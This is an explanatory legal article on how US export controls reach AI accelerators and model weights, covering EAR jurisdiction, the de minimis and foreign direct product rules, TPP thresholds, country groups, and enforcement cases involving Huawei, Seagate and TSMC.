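# Where AI chip and model-weight export controls apply: origin, production and use

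## What ties a chip or a model to one country's export law?

Export controls are laws under which certain goods, software and technical knowledge may not leave a country, or reach particular people, without the government's permission. Governments have long applied them to weapons and to "dual-use" items, meaning civilian products with military value. Since October 2022 the United States has also used them to keep the most powerful artificial-intelligence chips away from China. The agency in charge is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, and its rulebook is the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), in Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. BIS gives its reasons in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule on rented computing power that took effect on 19 November 2026: with enough advanced chips, a rival can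 train and run models that help with weapons design, cyber-espionage and disinformation. (BIS writes "Super Intelligence" there where its earlier rules have "artificial intelligence", in line with an executive order. The chips are the same.)

The design, manufacture, assembly, ownership and use of AI hardware can each happen in a different country, so lawmakers have to choose which of these facts brings the hardware under their state's law. Lawyers call such a fact a connecting factor. The choice is easier for a machine tool made in Ohio and shipped to Rotterdam, because US law applies when it leaves, but AI hardware seldom follows such a simple path.

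This section uses one example throughout. A company in California designs an accelerator, a chip built for AI arithmetic. A foundry in Taiwan, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs, fabricates it. A firm in a third country mounts it in a server. A data-centre operator in Malaysia buys and installs the server. A Shanghai company's subsidiary rents the server over the internet and trains a model on it. Someone then copies the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, to computers elsewhere. The finished chip has never been in the United States, the Chinese customer has never had physical possession of it, and the most valuable thing at the end of the chain is the file containing the weights.

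### Four connecting factors

| Connecting factor | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of inputs | Foreign-made chips that depend on American design software, machinery or parts | Chips that a rival makes without those inputs |
| Place of production | Everything made on home soil, wherever it later travels | The accelerator from the Taiwanese foundry |
| Destination or place of use | Shipments to a restricted country, whoever the buyer is | Goods that stop in a permitted country and move on, and use over a network |
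| Nationality or headquarters of a party | A restricted country's companies and their subsidiaries abroad | Buyers who hide their ownership, and independent firms that buy for somebody else |

The EAR use all four ties. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (text of 7 April 2026), they cover every US-origin item wherever it is, and anything physically inside the United States, even a parcel in transit between two foreign countries. According to BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country) of U.S.-origin items*, an American-made item stays under the regulations however often its owners resell it. Two further rules apply to foreign products based on their US inputs. The de minimis rule counts the share of controlled US content in a product, and the foreign direct product rule covers products made with specified US technology, software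 or equipment. Destination and headquarters mostly matter later, in deciding whether a given sale needs permission. Nationality can also matter when no item is involved, since the EAR cover some activities of "U.S. persons" anywhere in the world, including support for missile programmes and for certain military-intelligence users.

The accelerator is connected to Taiwan by its place of production, to the United States by its inputs, to Malaysia by its place of use, and to China by the renter's parent company. In a private lawsuit, a court uses a connecting factor to choose one governing law. Export control has no equivalent rule, so Taiwan, Malaysia and the United States can all regulate the same server at once. BIS states in section 734.12 that a company that complies with the EAR must still comply with foreign law, and that the reverse also holds.

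Governments need more than one factor mostly because trade moves to whatever gap a single factor leaves. A control on shipments to China leaves Chinese companies free to buy through foreign branches, so in October 2023 BIS added a headquarters test, which Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) describes as a measure against purchases through overseas subsidiaries. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) recounts that, until November 2026, firms with headquarters in China could still rent remote access to the restricted chips in data centres elsewhere, including some in Southeast Asia. Each added factor closes a gap but makes the facts harder to establish. A seller can read the destination on a shipping label, but has to investigate to learn which software a foreign chip designer used or who ultimately owns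 a cloud customer.

### Export, reexport and in-country transfer

Under section 734.13 of the EAR, an export includes "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", in any manner. The Californian designer therefore exports technology when it emails the chip's layout files to the foundry. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is also an export, called a "deemed export", to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer in San Jose who shows a controlled design to a Chinese citizen exports it to China, or to Canada if that person has since become a permanent resident there. The deemed-export definition does not cover object code, the compiled form of software that a machine runs.

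Under section 734.14, sending an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another is a reexport, whether it goes as a parcel or as data. Despite the prefix, no earlier export is required. If the accelerator is subject to the EAR, the foundry reexports it by sending it out of Taiwan, and the server firm reexports it again by sending the finished machine to Malaysia. A shipment that only passes through Singapore on its way to Shenzhen is a reexport to China.

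An in-country transfer is a change in the end use or end user of an item within one foreign country. Older BIS guidance, last updated in 2015, describes it more narrowly, as a handover from one person to another. If the data-centre operator in Malaysia first runs its own workloads on the servers and then starts to rent them out, the change in end use counts as an in-country transfer under section 734.16, even though no machine has moved or been handed over.

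Renting out computing capacity fits these definitions poorly, because the operator keeps the hardware and sends the customer only the results of a computation. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR". The remote access rule therefore attaches a licence requirement to the chips, both when a seller ships them and when their use later changes.

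### Jurisdiction is one question, the licence another

An item or activity is "subject to the EAR" when BIS has jurisdiction over it. BIS warns in section 734.2 against confusing this with a licence requirement. Many items that are subject to the EAR, including ordinary consumer products, can be shipped to most of the world without a licence. The regulations impose no obligations on items or activities that are not subject to the EAR.

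Under BIS's guidance, the first step is to determine whether the item is subject to the EAR. If it is, the next step is to find its Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), the code that identifies a controlled item, and check whether that classification requires a licence for the destination country. Even if it does not, the identity of the user or the intended use may require one. If a licence is required, a licence exception may still apply, which BIS's *License Exceptions* defines as an authorisation to export or reexport under stated conditions without the licence that would otherwise be necessary.

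An accelerator has the same status under US export law wherever the buyer is, because the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips applies worldwide. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept that scope in November 2026. Licence requirements, however, vary by buyer. A Dutch hospital's location does not trigger a licence requirement when it buys a few chips for its own research, but a Chinese buyer's location does. For Malaysian buyers, the requirement has changed over time. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 introduced a worldwide licence requirement, but BIS announced that May that it would not enforce it. Since 19 November 2026, a shipment to Malaysia has needed a licence unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the shipper files the necessary reports.

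A licence requirement is also not a ban, since BIS decides applications under a stated review policy. That policy can change while jurisdiction and the licence requirement stay the same. Under the October 2023 rules, BIS applied a presumption of denial to chip applications for China and a presumption of approval to many applications for countries of lesser concern. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips for China from presumed denial to case-by-case review. Exporters still have to apply for a licence after such a change, though newspapers tend to report it as a lifting of controls.

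A chip that needed no licence for export to the Netherlands is still subject to the EAR, though a reseller may assume that American law no longer applies to it. If the reseller ships the chip on to Shanghai, whether it needs a licence has to be determined again for the new destination.

### Which chips: 3A090, 4A090 and total processing performance

The first digit of an ECCN gives the category (3 for electronics, 4 for computers), and the letter gives the type of item (A for physical goods, D for software, E for technology). ECCN 3A090 covers advanced chips, and 4A090 covers the computers that contain them. A server can fall under a different ECCN because of another feature, such as encryption, so in October 2023 BIS added paragraphs ending in ".z" to nine other ECCNs to mark products that also meet the advanced-chip thresholds. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the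 Federal Register rule that made this change, also restructured 3A090 into two paragraphs, .a and .b.

The main yardstick is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and neural network computation consists largely of this step. The formula includes a factor of 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately in their data sheets. Bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers being multiplied and added.

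Nvidia's H100, in its fastest version, peaks at about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second without the speedup from skipping zeros. That is 495 MacTOPS, and 2 × 495 × 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. At 8 bits the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long, so a designer can't change the TPP by quoting that precision instead. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports TechCrunch's estimate that 12,000,000 TPP, the ceiling in the remote access rule, equals about 750 H100s, or 16,000 each after rounding. Regulators add up the TPP of the chips to get such totals, known as aggregate TPP.

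A chip falls under 3A090.a if its TPP is at least 4,800 (the H100's is more than three times that), or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density, roughly TPP per square millimetre of silicon, is at least 5.92. BIS added the density test in October 2023 because buyers could otherwise assemble the same computing power from many smaller chips. At the same time, it dropped an earlier test of how fast chips exchange data. Paragraph .b covers some weaker or less dense chips.

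A known weakness of TPP is that it measures a theoretical peak, which a chip never gets near if it has to wait for data from memory. Running a large trained model often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic speed, so two chips with equal TPP can perform very differently. BIS partly addressed this by adding a separate control on high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory beside an accelerator, in its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

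### Which countries: the country groups

The EAR sort countries into lettered groups by the reason for trust or concern, and one country can belong to several. Group A contains partners, with the closest in A:5. Group D contains countries of concern, with D:1 for national security, D:4 for missile technology, and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo. Group E contains the targets of the broadest embargoes.

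Country Group D:5 matters most for AI chips. It includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and Hong Kong counts as part of China. Macau is not in the group, so the chip rules repeat the phrase "Macau or a destination specified in Country Group D:5". The membership changes over time. Mondaq listed 23 countries in October 2023, and The Vanguard USA relayed a count of 22 in November 2026.

A country's group membership does not by itself determine whether chips sent there need a licence. The October 2023 chip rule applied to countries in D:1, D:4 or D:5 unless they also belonged to A:5 or A:6, a second tier of partners. Cyprus was in D:5 at the time but was exempt from the requirement because it was also in A:6. Malaysia is not in D:5, but in November 2026 BIS imposed a licence requirement on it by name, together with Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk that chips sent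 there would end up elsewhere.

### Why weights are the harder object

A chip is in one place at a time, has a serial number, and can be inspected by a customs officer. Model weights are a file, which is much easier to move. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a USB stick. Weights trained in Malaysia can be copied to a dozen destinations and a dozen end users the same day, and because the first holder keeps the original, an inventory would show nothing missing.

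Sending a controlled file abroad counts as an export, just as shipping goods does, but some transmissions are excluded. Under section 734.18, sending or storing unclassified technology or software is not an export, reexport or transfer if end-to-end encryption of an adequate standard protects it and nobody intentionally stores it in a D:5 country. Data in transit over the internet does not count as stored. For an encrypted file, the event that matters may instead be handing over a password or key, which needs the same authorisation as the file itself if the person handing it over knows that an unauthorised release will follow.

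Unlike hardware, technology and software can also fall outside the EAR if they are published so that anyone may obtain them and pass them on without restriction, with a few exceptions. BIS's one specific control on model weights, in its January 2025 rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, covered only certain advanced closed-weight models, not openly published ones.

The place of production is another possible tie. A foundry is in one place, but a training run can use several data centres. BIS allows for this in its remote access rule, which adds together facilities that operators have linked to work as a unified whole. If one data centre is in Malaysia and another in Japan, while the engineers directing the run are in Shanghai, any of the three could arguably count as the place where the weights were made. Another developer may later fine-tune the model, adjusting its weights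 with further training, in a fourth country. The 2025 rule based its coverage on the chips used in training and also covered fine-tuned versions. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS removed that provision in November 2026, along with ECCN 4E091, the classification it had created for weights.

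## When is a chip made abroad treated as American?

BIS can regulate an accelerator made at a Taiwanese foundry only on the basis of its American inputs, under either the de minimis rule or the foreign direct product rule. A product can fall outside one rule but still be covered by the other, so a foreign manufacturer has to check both.

### Counting American parts

"De minimis" is lawyers' Latin for something too small to matter. BIS sets out the calculation in a supplement to its scope rules, and it begins with the destination. The manufacturer lists the US-origin items in its product and works out which of them would need a licence if they travelled on their own to the country where the product is going. Only those items count as controlled content. The manufacturer ignores the licence requirements in part 744 of the EAR, which depend on the end user or the end use. The share is then:

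controlled share (%) = 100 × value of the controlled US-origin content ÷ value of the finished product

Both values are fair market prices. If a manufacturer buys American parts cheaply from a company in its own group, it must use the price an unrelated customer would pay. The product stays outside the EAR if the share is 25% or less for most destinations, or 10% or less for countries in Group E.

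Suppose a server maker outside the United States sells a machine for $100,000. It contains two accelerators made in the United States, worth $15,000 each, and $5,000 of American power supplies and cables that need no licence for China or the Netherlands. In the last two rows, the machine has only one accelerator and sells for less.

| Shipment | Controlled US content | Share | Subject to the EAR under this rule? |
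|---|---|---|---|
| Two accelerators, to Shanghai | $30,000 of $100,000 | 30% | Yes |
| Two accelerators, to Rotterdam | $0 of $100,000 | 0% | No |
| Two accelerators, to Shanghai, at a higher price | $30,000 of $120,000 | 25% | No |
| One accelerator, to Shanghai | $15,000 of $85,000 | 17.6% | No |
| One accelerator, to Iran | at least $15,000 of $85,000 | at least 17.6% | Yes |

The server for Rotterdam contains as much American hardware as the server for Shanghai, but none of it counts towards the American-content threshold, because the accelerators need no licence for the Netherlands. A manufacturer just above the threshold can get below it by, for example, adding more South Korean memory and charging for it, which lowers the American share of the server's price.

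The calculation makes jurisdiction depend on licence requirements, although BIS treats the two as separate questions. On the supplement's wording, a server bound for a Malaysian-owned data centre in practice had a 0% share until its accelerators began to need a licence for Malaysia. Its share has been 30% since then, so BIS gained jurisdiction over the server by changing a licence requirement.

Some foreign-made products fall under US export rules if they contain any controlled US content, however small the share. BIS lists powerful computers that contain certain controlled US semiconductors and are going to a group of restricted countries, military goods that contain US military parts and are going to Country Group D:5, and encryption technology built on controlled US encryption technology. It also lists certain lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, when the buyer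 will use them to make advanced chips. The lithography entry does not apply if the country the machine is first exported from also controls it. BIS notes that Japan has controlled these machines since July 2023 and the Netherlands since September 2024.

BIS added another exception in the remote access rule. Morrison Foerster describes it as a "see-through" provision under which reexporters may not rely on de minimis if they know that the US-origin chips inside a foreign product will end up in a data centre that rents more than the permitted computing power to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. Holland & Knight notes that reason to know at any point in the product's development, production or use is enough. For that end use, the server maker in the table cannot rely on de minimis, even if its server has a higher price or no accelerator.

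The calculation has a much larger gap for chips. An American part counts as "incorporated" only if it is essential to the product's functioning, normally sold with it, and shipped with it. Technology and source code used to design or produce the product do not count. The accelerator in the running example was designed in California, and the foundry may have used American machines at many steps, yet the finished chip may contain no US-origin parts. Nothing in the supplement makes the chip itself US-origin content once it is mounted in a server, either. Under this rule alone, a server full of such accelerators could be shipped to Shanghai without being subject to American export controls.

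### How the foreign direct product rule works

Section 734.9 extends the EAR to some foreign-made items. It contains about a dozen versions of one rule, each for a different combination of product and customer. Every version has the same kinds of conditions, which BIS lays out in a chart with columns for the inputs, the foreign product, and the destination or end user. An item becomes subject to the EAR under this section only if it meets all the conditions of a single version.

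The EAR define a "direct product" as the immediate product of using some technology or software. Technology means know-how, such as drawings and process recipes. Under the advanced computing version of the rule, the know-how or software must be subject to the EAR and belong to one of 27 listed ECCNs, several of which cover fairly ordinary semiconductor know-how. If the foundry makes a chip from controlled layout files that the Californian designer sent, the chip is the direct product of listed technology.

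The rule also covers an item made by "a complete plant or 'major component' of a plant" if the plant or component is itself the direct product of listed US-origin technology or software. BIS includes equipment "whether made in the United States or a foreign country", so a deposition tool (a machine that lays thin films on silicon) built in Singapore from American drawings qualifies.

BIS defines a major component as equipment that is "essential" to producing the item, including testing equipment, and one such machine is enough to meet the test. American firms such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA sell tools to almost every advanced chip factory, so a foundry would struggle to run a production line without any of their tools.

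What BIS calls the product scope covers both the input and the kind of foreign product made with it. Most versions of the rule limit the kind of product. The advanced computing version applies only to chips and computers in 3A090, 4A090 and the ".z" paragraphs, and to the technology for making 3A090 and 4A090 items. Other versions cover any kind of product, which makes them much broader. Under those versions, a memory chip, a router or a hard drive can qualify because of one machine in the factory.

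The destination scope or end-user scope then limits where the product is going or who takes part in the deal. A version of the rule may apply to a group of countries, a list of companies, or a use such as building a supercomputer in China.

The last element is "knowledge", which in the EAR includes reason to know, so a seller can't avoid the rule by declining to ask. It matters most in the versions that name companies, because a distributor may honestly not know that a shipment will end up in a listed company's product. It hardly matters in the advanced computing version, because the destination scope is now "any location worldwide".

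Sellers further down a supply chain rarely know how a chip was made. BIS therefore publishes a model certificate in which a supplier states that an item would be subject to the EAR if it went to particular places or customers. The certificate is voluntary, and BIS warns that a company holding one still has to investigate. BIS may also tell a company directly that a specific foreign item is subject to the EAR. If it does so orally, it must send written notice within two working days.

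### From 1959 to Huawei

The Commerce Department introduced the foreign direct product rule in 1959, and it stayed narrow for about sixty years. The national security version, still in section 734.9, keeps the old design. It applies only when the American input is sensitive enough that the recipient must give a written assurance before getting it, the foreign product is itself under national security controls, and the product is going to a country in Group D:1 or Group E. BIS later added versions for military parts and satellites, which caused little controversy.

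In May 2019 BIS put Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, on its Entity List, a register of foreign parties that need a licence to receive specified items. A listing applies only to items already subject to the EAR, so Huawei's chip-design subsidiary, HiSilicon, could still send designs to a foundry in Taiwan because the finished chips contained too little American content to exceed the de minimis limit.

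In May 2020 BIS wrote a new version aimed at those chips. It covered chips that a foreign foundry made to the designs of Huawei or its listed affiliates, using specified American technology or equipment, when the foundry knew the chips were going to Huawei. But because the rule depended on who had designed the chip, Huawei could still buy a standard chip designed by someone else and made on the same production line.

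In August 2020 BIS dropped the design condition. The current rule applies when a Huawei company marked with footnote 1 on the Entity List is a party to "any transaction" involving the product, whether as purchaser, intermediate consignee, ultimate consignee or end user. It also applies when the product will go into something that such a company makes, buys or orders. BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules* dates the footnote 1 licence requirement to this August rule. The rule has no output limit, so after August 2020 it could cover ordinary commercial products.

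By early 2022, the EAR contained four foreign direct product rules, scattered and without names of their own, according to Akin Gump's *US Government Clarifies, Reorganizes and Renames Descriptions* (2022). That February, BIS (2022) gathered them into section 734.9. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Control Rules on Foreign Made Goods to Be Amended* lists the clarifications that came with the move, including that the definition of "major component", which BIS had written for Huawei, applied to every version of the rule.

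### Seagate and the meaning of "essential"

The definition was already in dispute. Seagate, a hard-drive maker with its main US offices in California and a parent company incorporated in Ireland, kept selling to Huawei after August 2020, while its two main rivals, Western Digital and Toshiba, stopped. Over the following year Seagate sold Huawei more than 7.4 million drives, worth about $1.1 billion, without a licence.

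The drives were ordinary commercial products in the EAR's residual class, EAR99. Nothing in them made them subject to the EAR on the de minimis calculation, so whether US law applied depended on the factory equipment. Seagate used machines classified under ECCN 3B992 to work on the disks' surfaces, and those machines had been made with American technology classified under ECCN 3E991. If the machines were "essential" to producing a hard drive, every drive for Huawei needed a licence.

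According to BIS, Seagate had considered only the last stage of manufacture. The rule's wording gives some support to that approach. The product in question was a hard drive, and a machine that works on a disk surface at an earlier stage produces a disk rather than a hard drive. The rule also refers to "direct" products, and "direct" would mean much less if using any machine in a long production chain were enough.

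BIS looked at the whole production process. On that reading, the machine is essential because a factory that cannot make good disks cannot make drives. BIS could point to the definition's mention of testing equipment, which counts even though it adds nothing physical to a product. The EAR also define production as all production stages, including assembly, inspection and testing. BIS's reading seems to me to fit the text as it stood better, though under it a careful lawyer would call very few machines in a modern factory inessential.

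In April 2023, Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over five years to settle the case. BIS called this its largest standalone administrative penalty and said it was more than twice the company's estimated profit on the sales. Seagate also accepted outside audits and a suspended order that could cut off its access to US exports. Its chief executive, Dave Mosley, said the company had believed the sales were lawful. Because the case was settled, no judge ruled on which reading was correct, and manufacturers have had to plan around BIS's reading.

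### Advanced chips, country by country

The Huawei versions of the rule apply only when a named company is involved. Foreign foundries made most advanced chips, so in October 2022 BIS needed a version that covered a class of chips, whoever bought them. The advanced computing version again limited the rule to certain products, those classified under 3A090 and 4A090, and applied it when they were going to China. It also covered chips to be built into a computer or other listed equipment going there.

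That version also had an unusual second branch, which is still in force. It covers technology that a company headquartered in a restricted country has developed for producing a mask (a stencil for printing circuits), a wafer or a die. If a Shanghai company uses American software to design an advanced chip, its design file can be subject to the EAR. When it sends the file to a foundry in Taiwan, BIS can require a licence for the file as well as for the chip that comes back.

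BIS added two more versions of the rule at the same time. One covers any foreign item made with the required inputs that is for use in a supercomputer in China. The other covers any foreign item made with those inputs for Entity List companies marked with footnote 4, which BIS chose for their links to supercomputing and, later, AI. Neither version limits the type of product covered, so both apply to ordinary parts as well as advanced chips.

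In October 2023, to stop circumvention, BIS extended the rule for advanced chips from those destined for China to those destined for any D:1, D:4 or D:5 country that its licence requirement then covered, or for those countries' companies abroad. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule changed the wording to "destined to any location worldwide", which has remained after the rule itself ended. The rule also included a provision for model weights, since removed, that treated the chips used to train a model as the "plant" that produced its weights.

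The main versions now compare as follows.

| Version | Foreign-made product | Destination or customer |
|---|---|---|
| National security (the oldest design) | Items under national security controls | Groups D:1 and E |
| Entity List, footnote 1 (Huawei) | Any item | Listed Huawei companies |
| Entity List, footnote 4 (supercomputing and AI) | Any item | Listed companies |
| Advanced computing | Advanced chips, computers containing them, and related technology | Anywhere |
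| Chipmaking equipment (December 2024) | The most critical machines | Macau and Group D:5 |
| Entity List, footnote 5 (December 2024) | Other chipmaking equipment | Listed chipmakers, and advanced fabs in Macau and Group D:5 |

### The machine that contains a chip

Controls on chips would achieve less if China could buy the machines to make its own. BIS reported in its December 2024 rule that Chinese companies of concern had kept buying chipmaking machines that were produced outside the United States but still depended on American technology. Some manufacturers had used American tools to build the machines. Other machines could not work without a component, such as a controller chip, that depended on American technology.

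Earlier versions of the rule covered a product if it was made with American know-how or an American-derived machine. BIS kept that test in both new equipment versions and added another. These versions also cover a foreign machine if it contains a commodity made by a plant, or by an essential piece of plant equipment, that is the direct product of listed US technology or software.

Suppose a manufacturer in South Korea uses Korean drawings and tools to build an etching machine, which carves circuit patterns into silicon, for $5 million. The machine's control cabinet contains a $3 chip from a foundry in Taiwan that uses at least one essential tool of American design. If the machine belongs to one of the listed classes and is going to Shanghai, that chip makes it subject to the EAR.

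It is rarely practical to find out how a foundry made a $3 chip, so BIS added Red Flag 26 to its guidance on warning signs that a seller has to resolve before going ahead. If the machine contains any integrated circuit, the seller should suspect that the rule applies. BIS based this on its review of supply-chain data, which found that American tools, or foreign tools derived from American technology, are very common in fabs. A manufacturer could in theory rebut this presumption by tracing every chip in its machine to fabs without such tools. It would also have to trace packaging and testing, which count as production for this purpose.

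If the chip is made in the United States, the de minimis rule applies instead. The chip would be 0.00006% of the etcher's value, far below the usual 25% threshold. BIS therefore lowered the threshold to zero for the listed machines when they contain a US-origin integrated circuit classified anywhere in Categories 3, 4 or 5 of the control list (Category 5 covers telecommunications and information security). For the most critical machines, the zero threshold applies to shipments to Macau and D:5 countries. For the others, it applies to shipments to footnote 5 companies and, in the text of April 2026, to advanced fabs in Macau and D:5 countries. The result is the same whether the $3 chip comes from Taiwan or Texas, which was BIS's stated aim.

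The rule doesn't require a licence for every machine it covers. Even the most critical machines need no licence when a company ships them from one of the countries in a special supplement, unless the company's headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. Japan and the Netherlands, the two main foreign suppliers, are in the supplement, while South Korea and Taiwan are not. A country outside it can get the same treatment by adopting equivalent controls. A Dutch machine with a Taiwanese chip inside can therefore be subject to the EAR and still be exported to China without an American licence, if the Dutch government allows it. BIS explained that the listed governments belong to the multilateral export-control arrangements and can control the machines themselves.

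### The running example

The accelerator from the Taiwanese foundry meets every condition if it performs like an H100. It is made outside the United States, and that level of performance places it in 3A090.a, a covered category. It is the direct product of the designer's layout files, which are controlled technology from California, and the foundry's tools would independently satisfy the same condition. Any destination in the world meets the destination condition. The accelerator is therefore subject to the EAR before it leaves Taiwan, and the foundry only has to determine whether this particular shipment requires a licence.

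The accelerator remains subject to the EAR when the server firm installs it in a machine, because the destination scope includes chips that will become part of a computer bound for any country. The server is a 4A090 computer, which is on the output list, so it is also subject to the EAR if its maker relied on listed American technology or used an essential machine derived from it.

If the designer were in Munich and used no American software or know-how, the accelerator would still be covered because of the foundry's tools. If the designer were in Shanghai, its design file would probably be covered too. If the chip were a weak one with a TPP of 500, it would fall outside the advanced computing version, and the foundry could sell it to most customers without considering American law. The same chip would be covered if it were sold to a footnote 4 company, because the version for those companies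 applies to any item.

A foundry usually knows its own tools, but it may not know who is behind a customer or what final product a design will become. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) addressed this by giving foundries and packaging firms extra checks to carry out.

The accelerator falls outside every origin rule only if the fab used no listed American technology or software to make it, used no essential machine derived from either, and put no American parts in it. This is true however powerful the chip is.

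### Does the rule drive American inputs out?

The main objection to origin rules is that using them could weaken them. They give foreign companies that want to sell freely a reason to replace their American suppliers, and each extension gives more companies that reason. The United States could lose sales first and then jurisdiction, since neither rule covers a product without American inputs. Whether the rules' reach is legal is a separate question.

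The Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chipmakers' trade group, told BIS in 2024 that overseas markets account for more than 80% of US semiconductor sales, and that these sales fund the research that keeps US firms ahead, which in turn supports sales (SIA 2024). That is a reason to worry about lost customers, but the sales figure does not measure how many foreign firms have replaced American inputs because of the rules.

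In the 2000s the European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space advertised communications satellites free of parts covered by US arms-export rules, which allowed Chinese rockets to launch them. A satellite maker could do this by finding other suppliers for a limited number of parts. The de minimis rule gives manufacturers a similar reason to change their designs. The server in the table would fall outside the rule if it had one fewer accelerator or a more expensive chassis.

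The foreign direct product rule is much harder to avoid by redesigning a product. Replacing an American chip with a Taiwanese one doesn't help if the Taiwanese fab uses American tools. The manufacturer would need a fab that had replaced all of its essential American-derived machines, and few if any advanced fabs have. Western Digital and Toshiba gave up Huawei's business in 2020, although in principle they might have re-equipped their factories instead. In December 2024, more than four years after the first Huawei version of the rule, BIS found that American tools were still very common in fabs, which also suggests that the rule is hard to avoid. However, BIS published no figures with this finding and had an interest in reaching it.

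BIS described a large effort in China to build alternative suppliers, fund domestic toolmakers and replace foreign components, partly in response to the controls. It also pointed out that Chinese leaders had wanted an "independent and controllable" chip industry for decades, so some of this would have happened anyway, though nobody can know how fast.

BIS argues that if a machine cannot be shipped from an American factory to an advanced Chinese fab, the same machine built abroad with American technology should not be shipped there either. Without the rule, American toolmakers would lose the sale, and the Chinese fab would still get its equipment from a competitor that had used American technology to build it. Toolmakers would also have an incentive to move production abroad. BIS's argument does not depend on the rule being permanent.

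BIS drafted the December 2024 rule with some concern for the incentive to replace American parts. The rule exempts Japan, the Netherlands and other partners, which spares their toolmakers most of the licence burden and removes most of their reason to look for non-American parts. BIS also reviews applications to supply footnote 5 companies case by case when an uncontrolled foreign product does the same job, which amounts to accepting that a refusal would then lose an American-linked supplier its customer and achieve little. The pressure to remove American inputs is therefore strongest on suppliers in countries without an exemption and on Chinese manufacturers, who were already trying to do so.

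## How does a foundry decide whose chip it is making?

The advanced computing version of the foreign direct product rule covers a foreign-made chip only if the chip is powerful enough, and the foundry often has no direct way to tell. It makes dies, the small rectangles of silicon that carry the circuits, from layout files that another company drew, and a third company may finish the product after the wafers leave the factory. The foundry has to determine the chip's legal status before the wafers ship, relying mostly on what the customer says the chip will do.

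### TSMC, Sophgo and Huawei

In October 2024 news reports said that TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to study them, had found a die from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI accelerator. TSMC notified the US government and said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020, when the Huawei version of the foreign direct product rule began to restrict such sales. Reuters then reported that TSMC had suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, because a chip it had made for Sophgo matched the one in Huawei's product. In January 2025 BIS added Sophgo and 15 other companies to the Entity List.

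How the dies reached Huawei is not publicly established. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei, directly or indirectly. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million dies of the matching design and that most had probably gone to Huawei. In April 2025 Reuters, citing unnamed people, reported that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle a US investigation, but the report didn't establish that TSMC had broken the law.

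TSMC needed a licence to ship a chip above the 3A090 thresholds to any customer in China, so shipping one to Sophgo without a licence would have been unlawful even if Huawei had played no part and the chip was for Sophgo's own use. How much TSMC can be blamed depends largely on whether it could have recognised the chip's performance from the information it had.

### What a foundry can measure

In its January 2025 due diligence rule, BIS accepted that foundries often can't tell whether a customer's chip exceeds the performance thresholds. A contract may forbid the foundry to analyse the customer's design file, and performance is hard to work out from the file. The chip's performance can also change during packaging, when a factory cuts up the wafer, mounts the dies in a protective housing and adds external connections. Modern packages can hold several logic dies and stacks of high-bandwidth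 memory, so a customer can order a die below the thresholds from the foundry and pay a packager elsewhere to combine it with others into a product that exceeds them.

In October 2023 BIS warned foundries, in Red Flag 19, that a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory probably needed a licence, whatever the customer claimed. By January 2025 BIS had concluded that chips with fewer transistors, which the red flag did not cover, could also meet the thresholds.

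Rough arithmetic supports BIS here. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of about 15,800. A chip with the same TPP per transistor would reach the 4,800 threshold with about 24 billion transistors, and the lower threshold of 1,600 for dense chips with about 8 billion. A line of 50 billion transistors was therefore far too high to catch every controlled chip.

### The presumption of January 2025

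Under Note 1 to ECCN 3A090.a, which BIS added in January 2025, a foundry or packager that wants to ship an "applicable advanced logic integrated circuit" must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and that its designer intended or marketed it for data centres. The term covers logic chips made at the 16/14-nanometre generation or newer, so even a 5-nanometre phone processor is legally presumed to be a data-centre chip until somebody shows otherwise.

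BIS chose the manufacturing generation as the criterion because the foundry knows it immediately. The classification also affects jurisdiction, so a foundry that cannot overcome the presumption must in effect treat the chip as subject to the EAR.

A foundry can overcome the presumption by relying on the designer or by counting transistors. If the designer has approved or authorised status, the foundry may accept its statement that the chip is below the performance thresholds. Otherwise someone has to confirm the number of transistors in the finished package. BIS allows an approximation:

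approximate transistor count = sum over the logic dies in the package of (die area × transistor density of the manufacturing process)

The foundry can estimate the transistor count from the density and the area, without the customer's design file. The estimate can be well above the true number, because few designs fill a die as tightly as the process permits. A package with fewer than 30 billion transistors by this estimate overcomes the presumption. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, which leaves room for ordinary chips to grow.

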